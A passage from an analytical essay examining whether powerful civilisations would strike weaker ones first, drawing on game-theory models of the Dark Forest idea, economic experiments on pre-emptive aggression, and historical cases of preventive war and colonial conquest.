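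The formula also assumes that every failure leads to retaliation. Survivors may never work out who attacked them, and Korhonen admits that they may decide not to draw attention to themselves again. If only half of all failures led to retaliation, the 18.5 per cent would fall to about 9. Retaliation may also do limited harm. If an attacker with a thousand worlds would lose only one, an 18.5 per cent chance of retaliation means an expected loss of about 0.02 per cent, far too little to deter anyone by Korhonen's standard.

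### When the victim cannot hit back

He argues that when the gap is very wide, an invulnerable power has no need to attack, because destroying a victim that can never threaten it makes it no safer. If the victim can threaten it, the power must fear retaliation, so a strike seems unwise in that case too.

But threat logic concerns peoples that are harmless now and may become dangerous later. Korhonen compares the attacker to the United States before the first Soviet atomic bomb. His argument relies on the strike taking so long to arrive that the target can retaliate by then. The delay therefore offers little protection to a people that develops slowly or already has a sentinel nearby.

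It does even less against a power that wants resources, because such a power has a motive to attack people who could never harm it. In that case, Korhonen relies on the abundance of resources elsewhere and the gains from trade. He also concedes that some civilisations may become practically invulnerable to retaliation, and that some may kill for ideological or incomprehensible reasons. If the victim cannot retaliate, only a third party can punish the attack.

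### Fear of unseen onlookers

Any civilisation that learned of an unprovoked attack might conclude that it could be next. Korhonen thinks the likeliest witnesses are colonies of the victim's species or the attacker's. Colonies of the attacker's species would have particular reason to worry, because they compete with the attacker for the same kinds of worlds and might suffer from retaliation meant for it. Victims could also send a warning, which would travel faster than any weapon.

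He argues that an attacker risks punishment whether civilisations are rare or common. If they are far apart, the victim has centuries to spread out and arm itself. If they are close together, more of them will witness the attack. However, an attacker might avoid both risks if it has one close neighbour and no others for a great distance.

Chao Yu's *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015) draws a different lesson from Liu's picture of armed hunters. As Dam reports, Yu argues that an attacker can never be sure a more advanced civilisation won't notice its attack. A hunter who shoots a child in the forest may bring out more dangerous hunters looking for the shooter. Yu therefore thinks it is safest to stay hidden and avoid contact, without studying or destroying any civilisation one finds. This would spare a weaker civilisation, but only as long as the stronger one thought that attacking was more likely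 to expose it than leaving the weaker one alone.

In an earlier version of *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam also argued from Liu's premises against his conclusion. Suppose a civilisation that hides has a 5 per cent chance of being found, while one that attacks has a 30 per cent chance of being seen by others it has not found. If everyone destroys whatever they locate, attacking is far more dangerous than hiding, because killing one neighbour removes at most part of the 5 per cent risk and adds a 30 per cent risk. Each civilisation would then do better to hide, so a universe in which everyone strikes is unstable and one in which everyone hides is stable.

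The argument depends on an attack being easier to notice than a civilisation in hiding, and nobody has measured how easy either is to notice. Dam acknowledged that the argument would not restrain a power able to strike undetected.

Jebari and Asker argue that finding an advanced civilisation nearby would be evidence that civilisations are common. Suppose humans start out thinking that civilisations are equally likely to be rare or common, and that the chance of finding one nearby is 1 in 1,000 if they are rare and 1 in 2 if they are common. After finding one, humans should think civilisations are 500 times as likely to be common as rare. There would then probably be many others that humans hadn't seen. Since none of these has destroyed humanity, Jebari and Asker infer that some mechanism stops civilisations from attacking each other. If both sides reason this way, each can expect the other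 to hold back, and they avoid the Hobbesian trap.

But as Dam objects, they don't identify the mechanism, and humanity may have survived for other reasons. Other civilisations may not have noticed it yet, or may be unable to reach it. Even a violent universe would contain some young civilisations that had been lucky so far. Even in the simulation by changkun in which the strong often attacked the weak, some newcomers survived, and any of them could have concluded that something was protecting it.

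### Would anyone act?

Punishing an attacker would benefit everyone it might attack next, but the civilisation that does it bears the burden and may reveal its position. Each civilisation that saw the attack would therefore prefer another to respond. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

In *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, Navarro and Pereau (2026) apply the same kind of game to attacks on a civilisation whose location has become known. Each of *N* others can destroy it anonymously. In the standard version of such a game, each of them gains *v* if any of them destroys the target, and an attacker loses *c*. According to Dam, they find that the chance of at least one attack approaches 1 − *c*/*v* as *N* grows.

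To see why, let each civilisation attack with the same probability *p*. It will be willing to leave the choice to chance only if attacking and holding back are equally good. Attacking costs *c* for certain, while holding back loses *v* if nobody else attacks, so

(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ = c ÷ v

The chance that nobody attacks is (1 − p)ᴺ, which gets closer to c/v as *N* increases. If an attacker's losses are a tenth of what the attack is worth, each of 100 civilisations has only about a 2 per cent chance of attacking, but there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one does. A weak people can therefore be in great danger even if almost everyone who knows about it leaves it alone.

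Dam, Navarro and Pereau also say that "a world-killer will always emerge". Their formula does not support so strong a claim. If an attacker's losses are nine tenths of its gains, the chance of an attack falls to about 10 per cent, and if the losses exceed the gains, nobody attacks. Anonymity keeps the losses low in their game, but a serious risk of being seen would raise them.

The same mathematics applies to punishment. If a witness that punishes an attacker loses 60 per cent as much as it gains, the chance that anyone punishes the attacker is close to 40 per cent, even with thousands of witnesses. The loss is likely to be larger when the attacker is stronger, so a far more powerful civilisation has less reason to worry about witnesses than a moderately powerful one.

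Witnesses may also decide that they are in no danger. Dam describes a 2026 model by Che, Huang and Lim with one attacker and two possible victims. The attacker can attack them one at a time as long as the bystander thinks its own chance of being next is low enough. Attacks that use up more of the attacker's resources can even make this easier, perhaps because the bystander then expects the attacker to stop after one victim.

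Simulations suggest that onlookers can make a universe either safer or more violent. In that same simulation, the median share of discovered civilisations struck by non-hostile ones fell from 36 per cent to 14 per cent when every strike had a 60 per cent chance of revealing the attacker to everyone. It also fell to 14 per cent when changkun stopped civilisations from learning from the attacks they saw, so that they went on believing that almost nobody strikes. When they could learn, seeing attacks made them afraid, and fear led them to attack others.

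Tan built this second effect into a simulation published in September 2026, *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?*, in which civilisations appear and disappear within a limited galaxy. Nearby observers become more hostile after an attack, but Dam explains that an attacker considers possible retaliation only from its target. Tan found that a Dark Forest emerges only under some conditions. Because attackers ignore the onlookers, the simulation can't show how far fear of punishment would restrain them.

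### An incomplete list

Everyone so far has had to guess how unseen civilisations would behave. Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (current version September 2026) asks what an agent can work out without guessing. The answer rests on three facts. An agent can't know that it has found everyone, because failing to detect a civilisation doesn't prove that none exists. An agent it hasn't detected might observe its actions and respond. That response may come long after the decision, because nothing travels faster than light.

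Ten of the sixteen published treatments Dam examined leave out unseen agents. Their conclusions may be correct for the situations they describe, but adding an unseen agent can reverse them.

Dam illustrates this with an agent that wants to survive for as many steps as possible and a known aggressor, a neighbour certain to attack in every later step. These settings reproduce Dam's figures: the agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step in which nobody it has found attacks it, each attack by the neighbour has a 99 per cent chance of destroying the agent, and a first strike by the agent has a 90 per cent chance of removing the neighbour.

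With only two players, an agent that strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.630 steps, counting the first step and two later ones. An agent that does nothing can expect 1.908, so striking is better by 0.722 steps.

Now suppose an unseen agent might act. In the worst case for striking, it would destroy the agent in response to a strike but protect it if it held back. Striking would then give 1.9 steps and doing nothing 2.8, a difference of 0.9 in favour of doing nothing. If η is the chance that an unseen agent acts, striking is still best whatever that agent might do only if

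(1 − η) × 0.722 > η × 0.9

This means that η must be below 0.722 ÷ (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. The same calculation gives lower thresholds over longer periods.

| Later steps considered | Gain from striking if nobody else acts | Most that striking could lose if an unseen agent acts | Striking is best under every belief only if the chance that one acts is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
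| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 7.28 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

The threshold is always under one half because the possible loss always exceeds the expected gain. An unseen agent could give one course of action the worst possible result and the other the best. The gap between those results must be larger than the gap if no agent intervened.

The threshold over 200 steps is very low because unseen agents might help. An unprotected agent with a 10 per cent chance of dying in each step rarely lives long, so removing one aggressor gains it only about seven steps, whereas an unseen protector could keep it alive for all 200. If unseen agents could attack but never protect, the threshold would be about 0.47 for all three periods. A power that thinks nobody could protect it so well can therefore tolerate much more doubt than a threshold of 0.039 allows.

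Unseen agents don't always make restraint safer. Dam constructs a case in which striking provokes a weak agent to attack the striker, and because of that attack, a strong agent that would otherwise have attacked does better to stay away. The striker survives an expected 4.87 steps, against 1.97 if it does nothing.

Dam's result therefore supports neither striking nor restraint. It shows that an agent cannot tell which is better from what it knows about the neighbour it has found, even if it knows exactly what that neighbour will do. If it knew the distance to the nearest unseen agent, it could rely on the two-player answer until a response from that agent had time to arrive, but it can't know that distance. Sharing records with other civilisations would not help enough, because no civilisation's records would show what would have happened if it had acted differently.

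A power can still act on what it thinks is likely. If it believes that strangers would punish an attack more often than they would reward one, it has a reason for restraint. That reason is stronger the more strangers it thinks are watching and the more harm they could do. A more powerful civilisation has less to fear from most of them, although one it has never detected might be stronger than it is.

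## Do people and states really strike first out of fear?

If fear alone can cause an attack, we would expect some people to pay to disable a stranger who can disable them, even when neither gains anything by attacking. Experimenters have tested this with small sums of money.

### The red button

In *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013), two strangers play a game in which each starts with 1,500 yen and has 60 seconds to press a red button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. If neither presses, both keep all their money.

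About half the players pressed the button. Some might have done so out of spite, because pressing first also leaves a player richer than the other. To test for this, a control version gave only one of the two players a button. That player had nothing to fear, and only one in 26 pressed it.

Later experiments used different stakes. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a replication with 176 Japanese students. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues tested 399 students, some alone and some in groups of three. In *The Value of Hope* (2017), Chipman reports a version by Nir Halevy of Stanford, played for dollars.

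We can work out when pressing makes financial sense. Let *c* be what a player loses by pressing first, L what a player loses if the other presses first, and *r* the chance that the other will press. If both are equally quick, pressing is better when

r > 2c ÷ (L + c)

| Experiment | Starting sum | Loss from pressing first | Loss if the other presses first | Pressing pays if *r* is above | Share who pressed |
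|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 100 | 1,000 | 18% | about 50% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 yen | 100 | 500 | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 yen | 100 | 400 | 40% | about 40% |
| Halevy, control group | $3 | $0.50 | $2.50 | 33% | 50% |

Players who pressed in the first game could expect more money than those who waited, because so many others were pressing, but in the second game they could expect less. The threshold is below one half in all four games, so pressing is risk-dominant in each, but at least half the players still waited. People seem more willing to trust a stranger than risk dominance implies, at least when they play only once and stand to lose a few dollars.

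In the 2017 replication, students who pressed said afterwards that they had worried more about the other player pressing first than those who waited did (5.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). The experimenters had also divided the students into two groups by their taste in paintings, but the same share, 19 per cent, pressed whether they faced a member of their own group or the other one.

### How much of it is fear

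The control result has not held up as well. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, repeated both versions with 140 Chinese students. When both players had a button, 57 per cent pressed. When only one did, 32 per cent pressed, far more than the one in 26 in the earlier experiment. The instructions may explain some of the difference, because they described pressing as a way to prevent the other player from causing a loss, even to students whose partner had no button.

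The same students then played again with an additional blue button, which cost each side 10 coins and ruled out any attack. Only 13 per cent of those facing an armed partner now chose the harmful red button, and 17 per cent of those facing an unarmed one. In a game run by Kashihara and Shimizu (2024), 1,153 people in Japan could attack, pay for a shield or do nothing. About 13 per cent attacked, while more than 40 per cent bought the shield. Attacking gave no protection in that game, so those who chose it probably wanted to do harm or misunderstood the rules. Most people who strike first in these games would apparently prefer a purely defensive option if they had one.

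Halevy's results on fear are mixed. Players he had led to feel afraid pressed the button 49 per cent of the time, about as often as the control group, while those he had led to feel hopeful pressed it only 31 per cent of the time. But he produced these feelings by asking people to recall events from their own lives, and remembering something frightening is different from being afraid of the other player. In his other experiments, a higher risk of attack led to more strikes.

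### When one side is ahead

Mifune and colleagues found that groups of three attacked single opponents in the button game about twice as often as individuals attacked each other. But players in the game are equals, and the groups were not really stronger. A lone player could press the button just as fast and, by winning, take 400 yen from each of the three members. The experimenters suggest that the groups may have feared this larger loss, or may have expected a lone opponent to be frightened enough to attack.

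Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, had pairs of players earn money over many rounds. Either player could disable the other, who then lost all past earnings and most future ones. Up to 80 per cent of players attacked. By comparing four versions of the game, they found that players did not attack out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that the other player would. They also found that trust could greatly reduce the attacks.

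A later experiment added an arms race. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), 228 Australian students played in pairs for 13 rounds. Each could buy one "rocket" a round for a dollar, and could strike for $1.50. A strike earned the attacker nothing and destroyed the side with fewer rockets, or both sides if they had the same number.

| Version | Number of pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
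|---|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and can see each other's | 29 | 45% |
| Both start with no rockets and cannot see each other's | 29 | 10% |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and both can see | 30 | 70% |
| The same, but the two can also share $7 each round | 26 | 27% |

An unequal start therefore made attacks more common, but a wide gap seemed safer than a narrow one. Of the 21 strikes in the third version, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart. In seven of the nine peaceful pairs, one side kept a lead of at least one and a half rockets. A player half a rocket behind can take the lead with one purchase, but a player one and a half behind cannot, so the stronger player can safely wait and strike only if the other starts to catch up. The evidence is weak, though, because nine of the leading players struck in the first round, before a wider gap could open. The wide gaps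 may have been a result of peace rather than its cause.

The last version supports the view that trade discourages attacks even when one side is stronger. The players divided the $7 equally in 89 per cent of their bargains, so the better-armed side rarely used its rockets to demand tribute. But nobody in this game could take what the other had earned, so the result is weak evidence of how a power would act if it could gain more by seizure than by trade.

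### Fighting over a future loss

Another experiment, reported in *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), tested the commitment problem without any fear of attack. A declining player and a rising player divide 10 tokens and then another 10. The rising player makes an offer each time, and only the declining player can start a war. Each side loses 5 tokens if there is a war, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning at first but 30 per cent later.

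With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the declining player can expect 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting at once. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage, and any promise about the second is worthless, so in theory the declining player always fights. With a 70 per cent chance, the declining player can expect only 9 tokens from fighting, so an offer of 9 or 10 should prevent a war.

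| Version | Prediction | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 57% |
| First chance of winning is 70% | Peace | 41% |
| The rising player's promise is binding | Peace | 44% |
| The two can exchange messages first | War | 29% |
| The same two players meet 20 times | War | 37% |
| War costs each side 9 | Peace | 27% |
| War costs each side 1 | War | 72% |

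The differences mostly go in the direction the theory predicts, but they are much smaller than a contrast between certain war and certain peace. Non-binding messages reduced wars more than binding promises did. One reason is that rising players who could bind themselves offered too little in 42 per cent of cases. The last row is the most relevant to a very powerful attacker, which would lose little by going to war. Since fighting also brought declining players more money on average, the experiment cannot show whether they feared the future or wanted the larger sum.

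Halevy thinks his results apply better to everyday relationships than to governments, which have institutions and procedures for making such decisions. For states, we have to rely on history, where there is no control group.

### The destruction of Carthage

In 201 BC, Rome defeated Carthage for the second time. The peace treaty left Carthage only ten warships, charged it 10,000 talents of silver over 50 years and forbade it to wage war without Roman consent. Carthage still became rich again. The Roman senator Cato visited in the 150s BC, came home alarmed, and began ending his speeches by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. His opponent Scipio Nasica wanted to spare the city because he thought fear of a rival kept the Romans disciplined.

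In 150 BC Carthage broke its treaty with Rome by fighting the Numidian king Masinissa, a Roman ally who had been taking its land. Carthage lost, and Rome declared war the next year. The Carthaginians gave up 300 children as hostages and then their weapons, which the ancient historian Appian put at 200,000 sets of armour and 2,000 catapults. After they had disarmed, the Roman consuls ordered them to abandon their city and settle about ten miles from the sea. They refused and rearmed, making about 100 shields and 300 swords a day by Appian's account. The Romans took the city in 146 BC after a three-year siege, burned it and sold about 50,000 survivors into slavery.

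People at the time disagreed about Rome's motive. The Greek historian Polybius, who was there when Carthage fell, reports that some Greeks praised Rome for removing a lasting threat, while others saw a new lust for domination. He also says the Romans had decided on war long before and were waiting for a good pretext. Modern historians still disagree. William Harris, in *War and Imperialism in Republican Rome* (1979), stresses the Roman appetite for glory and plunder. Ulrich Kahrstedt argued early in the 20th century that Rome was afraid of Masinissa, who might have captured Carthage and become a dangerous rival himself.

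Carthage could hardly have threatened Rome in 149 BC, having just lost to Numidia. Rome more plausibly feared that Carthage would recover, since many Romans had grown up on stories of Hannibal's invasion of Italy. That fear would also explain why Rome ordered the Carthaginians to move inland. Carthage soon proved that a disarmed port could rearm, but a people living away from the sea could not easily become a naval power again. However, the order would also have suited anyone who wanted the city's land and trade. The case shows that a stronger power may destroy a people that has already disarmed, but not whether it does so out of fear or to take their resources.

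### The American debate over preventive war

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Korhonen compared an attacker facing a future rival to the United States in this period. Some Americans did want to attack. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb's construction, wrote that if America were "ruthlessly realistic", it would destroy the capacity of any country that was not a firm ally to make atomic weapons. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him, and President Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

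The military's actual plans were for a war that the Soviet Union had started, and they gave little reason to expect an easy victory. In 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of western Europe. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of April 1950, considered a preventive attack and rejected it on the grounds that it would probably not be decisive and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

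The idea returned when both sides were developing hydrogen bombs. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might drive the country into war or dictatorship, and that the country might then have a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment. This is close to Powell's argument that a state may fight to escape the expense of permanent deterrence. In 1954 the Air War College presented Project Control, a plan to use American air power to force Soviet concessions by ultimatum, and to attack if Moscow refused. Robert Bowie, a senior State Department planner, called it another version of preventive war.

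Eisenhower decided against preventive war. He asked his officers what anyone would do with a ruined, ungoverned territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and told reporters in August 1954 that he would not listen seriously to such a proposal. In January 1955 his government formally rejected preventive war as policy.

The debate shows that leaders can see a rival becoming able to destroy their country and still not strike. But the United States was not far more powerful in the sense used here, because the Soviet army could have done terrible harm to America's allies. There were both practical and moral objections to striking, so we can't know whether the moral ones would have been enough if victory had been easy.

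### How often states strike first

Pre-emptive wars are rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classed only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

Preventive motives are harder to count because they often accompany others. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow assigned 107 motives to 94 wars involving great or rising powers since 1648. He classed 62 as a desire for standing, 19 as security and 8 as material interest, so fear and material gain together made up only about a quarter of the motives. Another historian might well classify the same wars differently.

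The political scientist Graham Allison, whose work Abbink and colleagues cite in *Preventive Wars*, gives a much higher figure. He found that 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one ended in war. But his cases are famous rivalries between fairly equal powers, and he counts any war between them, whoever started it and for whatever reason. Reiter and Lebow, by contrast, studied wars, so their figures do not show how many dangerous shifts in power passed peacefully.

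Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps avoided this problem for one kind of threat in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). For the period from 1941 to 2000, they compared nuclear programmes that other states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, with programmes that were left alone. States were more likely to attack when they had fought the country seeking the weapon before, when the two countries' foreign policies diverged, and when that country was highly autocratic. A growing ability to do harm was therefore not enough by itself to prompt an attack. States also considered who would have that ability, which Liu's civilisations cannot find out.

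### Israel's attack on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, military commanders and scientists. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within a year, perhaps within months, which he called a danger to Israel's survival. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The day before the attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran's leaders had long called for the end of the Israeli state.

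Critics answered that being able to build a bomb is different from deciding to build one. The American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had testified in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The head of the atomic agency, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. Many international lawyers considered the attack illegal, since self-defence requires an actual or at least imminent attack by the other side. Iran and the United States were also due to hold another round of nuclear talks two days after the attack began.

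The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran's government reported more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. The strikes seriously damaged the programme, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. A preventive strike can thus leave the attacker knowing less about the danger it wanted to remove.

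Israel was willing to accept the losses it expected from attacking Iran, but Iran could still hit back, and the two had been enemies for decades. Rome had a similar history with Carthage, and the United States had a bitter rivalry with the Soviet Union. These cases show that a strong state may attack a weaker one because it fears what that state could become, and that others with the same fear hold back. They don't show how often a power would feel such fear towards a people that had never been able to hurt it. Such peoples rarely appear in the records of preventive war, perhaps because stronger powers saw no threat in them, or because the powers that attacked them wanted their land and labour.

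## What happened when powerful peoples met weaker ones?

Most examples of peoples who had never been able to hurt their attackers come from the history of conquest and settlement. Much of that history began in 1492, when Columbus reached the Caribbean, and Hawking had it in mind as a comparison when he warned about contact with extraterrestrials. The outcomes include some of the worst on record, but some peoples kept their land for centuries.

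### Counting the dead in the Americas

In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019), Koch, Brierley and colleagues estimated that the population of the Americas fell from 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600, a drop of 90 per cent.

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans came, so historians estimate the population from the sizes of armies, tribute records, the remains of houses and later censuses. Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for different regions, added them up in every possible combination and took the middle of the results. Half of the totals lie between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They didn't try to separate good estimates from bad ones, and the published figures for Mexico alone run from under 3 million to over 52 million. Their method also treats errors in different regions as unrelated. If historians who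 estimate too high for Mexico also estimate too high for Peru, the true uncertainty is wider than this range.

Recent DNA evidence contradicts some of the highest population estimates. The Florida Museum describes a study that used DNA segments shared between ancient skeletons to estimate that 10,000 to 50,000 people lived on Hispaniola and Puerto Rico shortly before Europeans arrived. Columbus had told his patrons there were a million, and one modern estimate for Hispaniola alone was 8 million.

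The share of people who died is less uncertain than the number, unless the starting population was very small. If 6 million remained in 1600, a starting population of 40 million implies a loss of 85 per cent, and one of 112 million implies 95 per cent. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's 1939 estimate implies a loss of only 29 per cent, but he relied on counts that colonial officials made after epidemics had killed many people.

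### Disease, war and forced labour

Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to diseases new to the Americas, such as smallpox, measles and influenza. A new disease often killed about 30 per cent of a population. If eight diseases arrive one after another and each kills 30 per cent of the people still alive, about 6 per cent of the original population survives (0.7⁸).

Biology may only partly explain why these diseases were so deadly. Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022), in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, point out that smallpox and measles still killed Europeans at an estimated rate of 30 per cent after many centuries of exposure. In the Americas, where nobody had survived an earlier outbreak, adults and children fell ill together, and few people were left to nurse the sick or bring in the harvest. War, slavery and forced relocation made the epidemics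 worse and kept birth rates low.

Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, argues that disease can't explain why some peoples fared so much worse than others. In Peru, civil wars caused most of the population decline during the first two decades of Spanish rule. The Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics. The Taíno of the Caribbean were close to extinction before smallpox reached them in 1518. The Taíno example is less certain, because *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* dates the first smallpox epidemic on Hispaniola to 1507.

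Nobody has reliably worked out what share of Indigenous deaths was caused by disease, war or forced labour. Collen and colleagues note that the written sources could be biased either way. Colonial writers had a motive to understate the harm of colonial rule, while early defenders of Indigenous peoples had a motive to play down disease and stress Spanish cruelty. The causes also overlap, since both disease and forced labour contribute to the death of a hungry, overworked miner who catches measles.

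### Crash and recovery in Brazil

Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, used modern censuses to study the effects of contact on the 238 Indigenous societies in Brazil that have survived it. About three quarters of the societies known when colonisation began have died out.

Much of the population loss came before lasting peaceful contact. The 22 groups with earlier estimates had on average been 5.5 times larger than they were when that contact began. In the 24 groups with good records for the next 20 years, the population fell by a further 43 per cent on average, reaching its lowest point about nine years after contact.

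Most of the surviving groups then grew by about 4 per cent a year, among the fastest rates recorded for any human population. At that rate, a people that has lost 80 per cent of its members regains its old numbers in about 41 years. Half the groups had shrunk to 108 people or fewer, and a few recovered from fewer than ten. Some of this growth came from migration and from groups merging, and the data leave out every society that disappeared. Still, these peoples grew much faster than the 1 per cent a year that Korhonen assumed for the survivors of an interstellar attack. Hamilton and colleagues add that lasting recovery requires enough protected land to live on.

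*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that struck 59 societies between 1875 and 2008 and killed more than 11,000 people. Death rates fell over the period. They also fell with the time since a society's first peaceful contact, so the early years of contact are dangerous even when the visitors mean no harm.

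### Mexico: conquest with local allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. They had horses, steel and some guns, but the Aztec empire ruled millions of people. In June 1520 its warriors drove the Spaniards out of the capital, Tenochtitlán, and killed hundreds of them. Cortés took the city the next year with the help of tens of thousands of Indigenous allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and others from cities tired of paying the empire tribute. Before the city fell, smallpox had spread from the coast to the capital within five months and killed the Aztec ruler, Cuitláhuac.

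Cortés's army was therefore not far more powerful than the Aztecs in the sense used here. It could not have coerced them without heavier losses than it would readily accept. It won because other Mexicans joined it, expecting to gain from an Aztec defeat. Its allies from Tlaxcala kept their own local government under Spanish rule and obtained privileges that defeated cities did not.

The Spaniards wanted gold at first, and then a steady income. The crown granted conquerors the right to collect tribute and labour from particular towns, a system called the *encomienda*, and the conquerors often relied on local nobles to do the collecting. This was subjugation, and the new rulers had a strong reason to keep their taxpayers alive. But if central Mexico had 20 million people before the conquest, as many historians think, it had lost 87 per cent of them by 1568. Spanish ranchers then moved their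 herds onto much of the empty land.

### Tasmania and California: settlers who wanted land

Madley (2004), in *Patterns of frontier genocide 1803–1910*, compared the destruction of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, the Yuki of California and the Herero of Namibia, and found a similar sequence in all three. Settlers abused the indigenous people and took the land and food they lived on. The indigenous people fought back with raids. The settlers could not quickly defeat these guerrillas, so they turned to killing the whole population, then confined the survivors in camps where hunger, overwork and neglect killed many more.

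When the British arrived in Tasmania in 1803, between 4,000 and 7,000 people lived there. Sheep farming brought the great change. The number of sheep rose from 54,600 in 1816 to 791,120 in 1828, and the number of colonists more than tripled between 1820 and 1828. Farms and pasture came to cover nearly 30 per cent of the island, including the best hunting grounds. Sealers and settlers also abducted women and children.

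The Aboriginal Tasmanians went to war in 1826 and killed 42 colonists in two years. In November 1828 the governor declared martial law, which made it legal to kill Aboriginal people until settlers had driven them from the settled districts. Henry Melville, a journalist of the time, wrote that more than two thirds of them died within a year. The government later moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where only 47 were still alive in 1847. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today, many of them through women who had lived with sealers.

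The California gold rush brought settlers even faster. *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, the USC Shoah Foundation's summary of a 2016 lecture, puts the non-Indigenous population at 14,000 or fewer before gold was discovered in 1848 and over 360,000 by 1860. Between 1846 and 1873 the Indigenous population fell from 150,000 to 30,000. Vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 people, or 8 to 13 per cent of that decline. Disease, hunger, exposure and forced removal account for most of the rest, but these were often results of policy too. On the Round Valley reservation in 1860, officials expected working people to live on less than 1,000 calories a day, and soon cut the ration to less than 400.

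Adhikari, in *‘We are Determined to Exterminate Them’*, asks why meetings between hunter-gatherers and commercial livestock farmers so often ended this way. Sheep and cattle need a great deal of land but few workers, and they spread quickly. In Queensland in the early 1860s, the frontier moved by up to 300 kilometres a year. The animals fouled the water and drove away game, so hungry hunter-gatherers killed livestock to eat, and farmers answered with massacres. The farmers lived far apart, were often in debt and could lose everything in a raid, so they were afraid and quick to attack anyone they suspected.

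Adhikari contrasts these farmers with herders who kept animals mainly for their own use, such as the Khoikhoi of southern Africa. These herders also pushed hunter-gatherers off their land, but more slowly, and they sometimes took them in as dependants or lived alongside them. Herders with nowhere to sell meat or wool eventually have enough animals, while farmers who sell to the world market can always use more pasture. This difference between satiable and unbounded aims mattered more than any gap in weapons. Not all the killers were Europeans. The Griqua, a southern African people of mixed Khoikhoi and European descent, massacred San hunter-gatherers who preyed on their cattle.

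### The Herero and Nama

Germany claimed what is now Namibia in 1884. Settlers wanted grazing land and cattle, but also African workers. In January 1904 the Herero, who had lost much of their land and many of their cattle, rose up and killed more than 100 Germans. Germany sent thousands of soldiers under General Lothar von Trotha, who defeated the Herero in August, drove them into the desert and had his troops guard the waterholes. In October he ordered his men to shoot every Herero they found within the German borders.

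Theodor Leutwein, the colony's governor, had opposed destroying the Herero because the colony needed them as herders and labourers. The general's policy prevailed for several months, until the government in Berlin cancelled the order in December. By then the Nama, who lived farther south, were also fighting the Germans. The army held the survivors of both peoples in camps and forced them to work, and about half the prisoners died. Before the war there were perhaps 80,000 Herero and 20,000 Nama. A census in 1911 counted about 15,000 Herero and 10,000 Nama.

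The colonial government took the land and forced the remaining Africans to work for Europeans. So Europeans had an economic interest in keeping the Herero alive from the start, but it didn't protect the Herero while the army was in charge. Madley quotes a missionary's report that settlers thought Africans had a right to exist only so far as they were useful to white people.

### The Moriori, who chose not to fight

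The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, descended from the same Polynesian settlers as the Māori. They had lived apart from the Māori for centuries and had a law against killing, which they attributed to an ancestor named Nunuku. In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed there on a European ship with guns, clubs and axes. Wars among the Māori had pushed the two tribes off their lands, and they had heard that the islands had plenty of food and that the people there did not fight.

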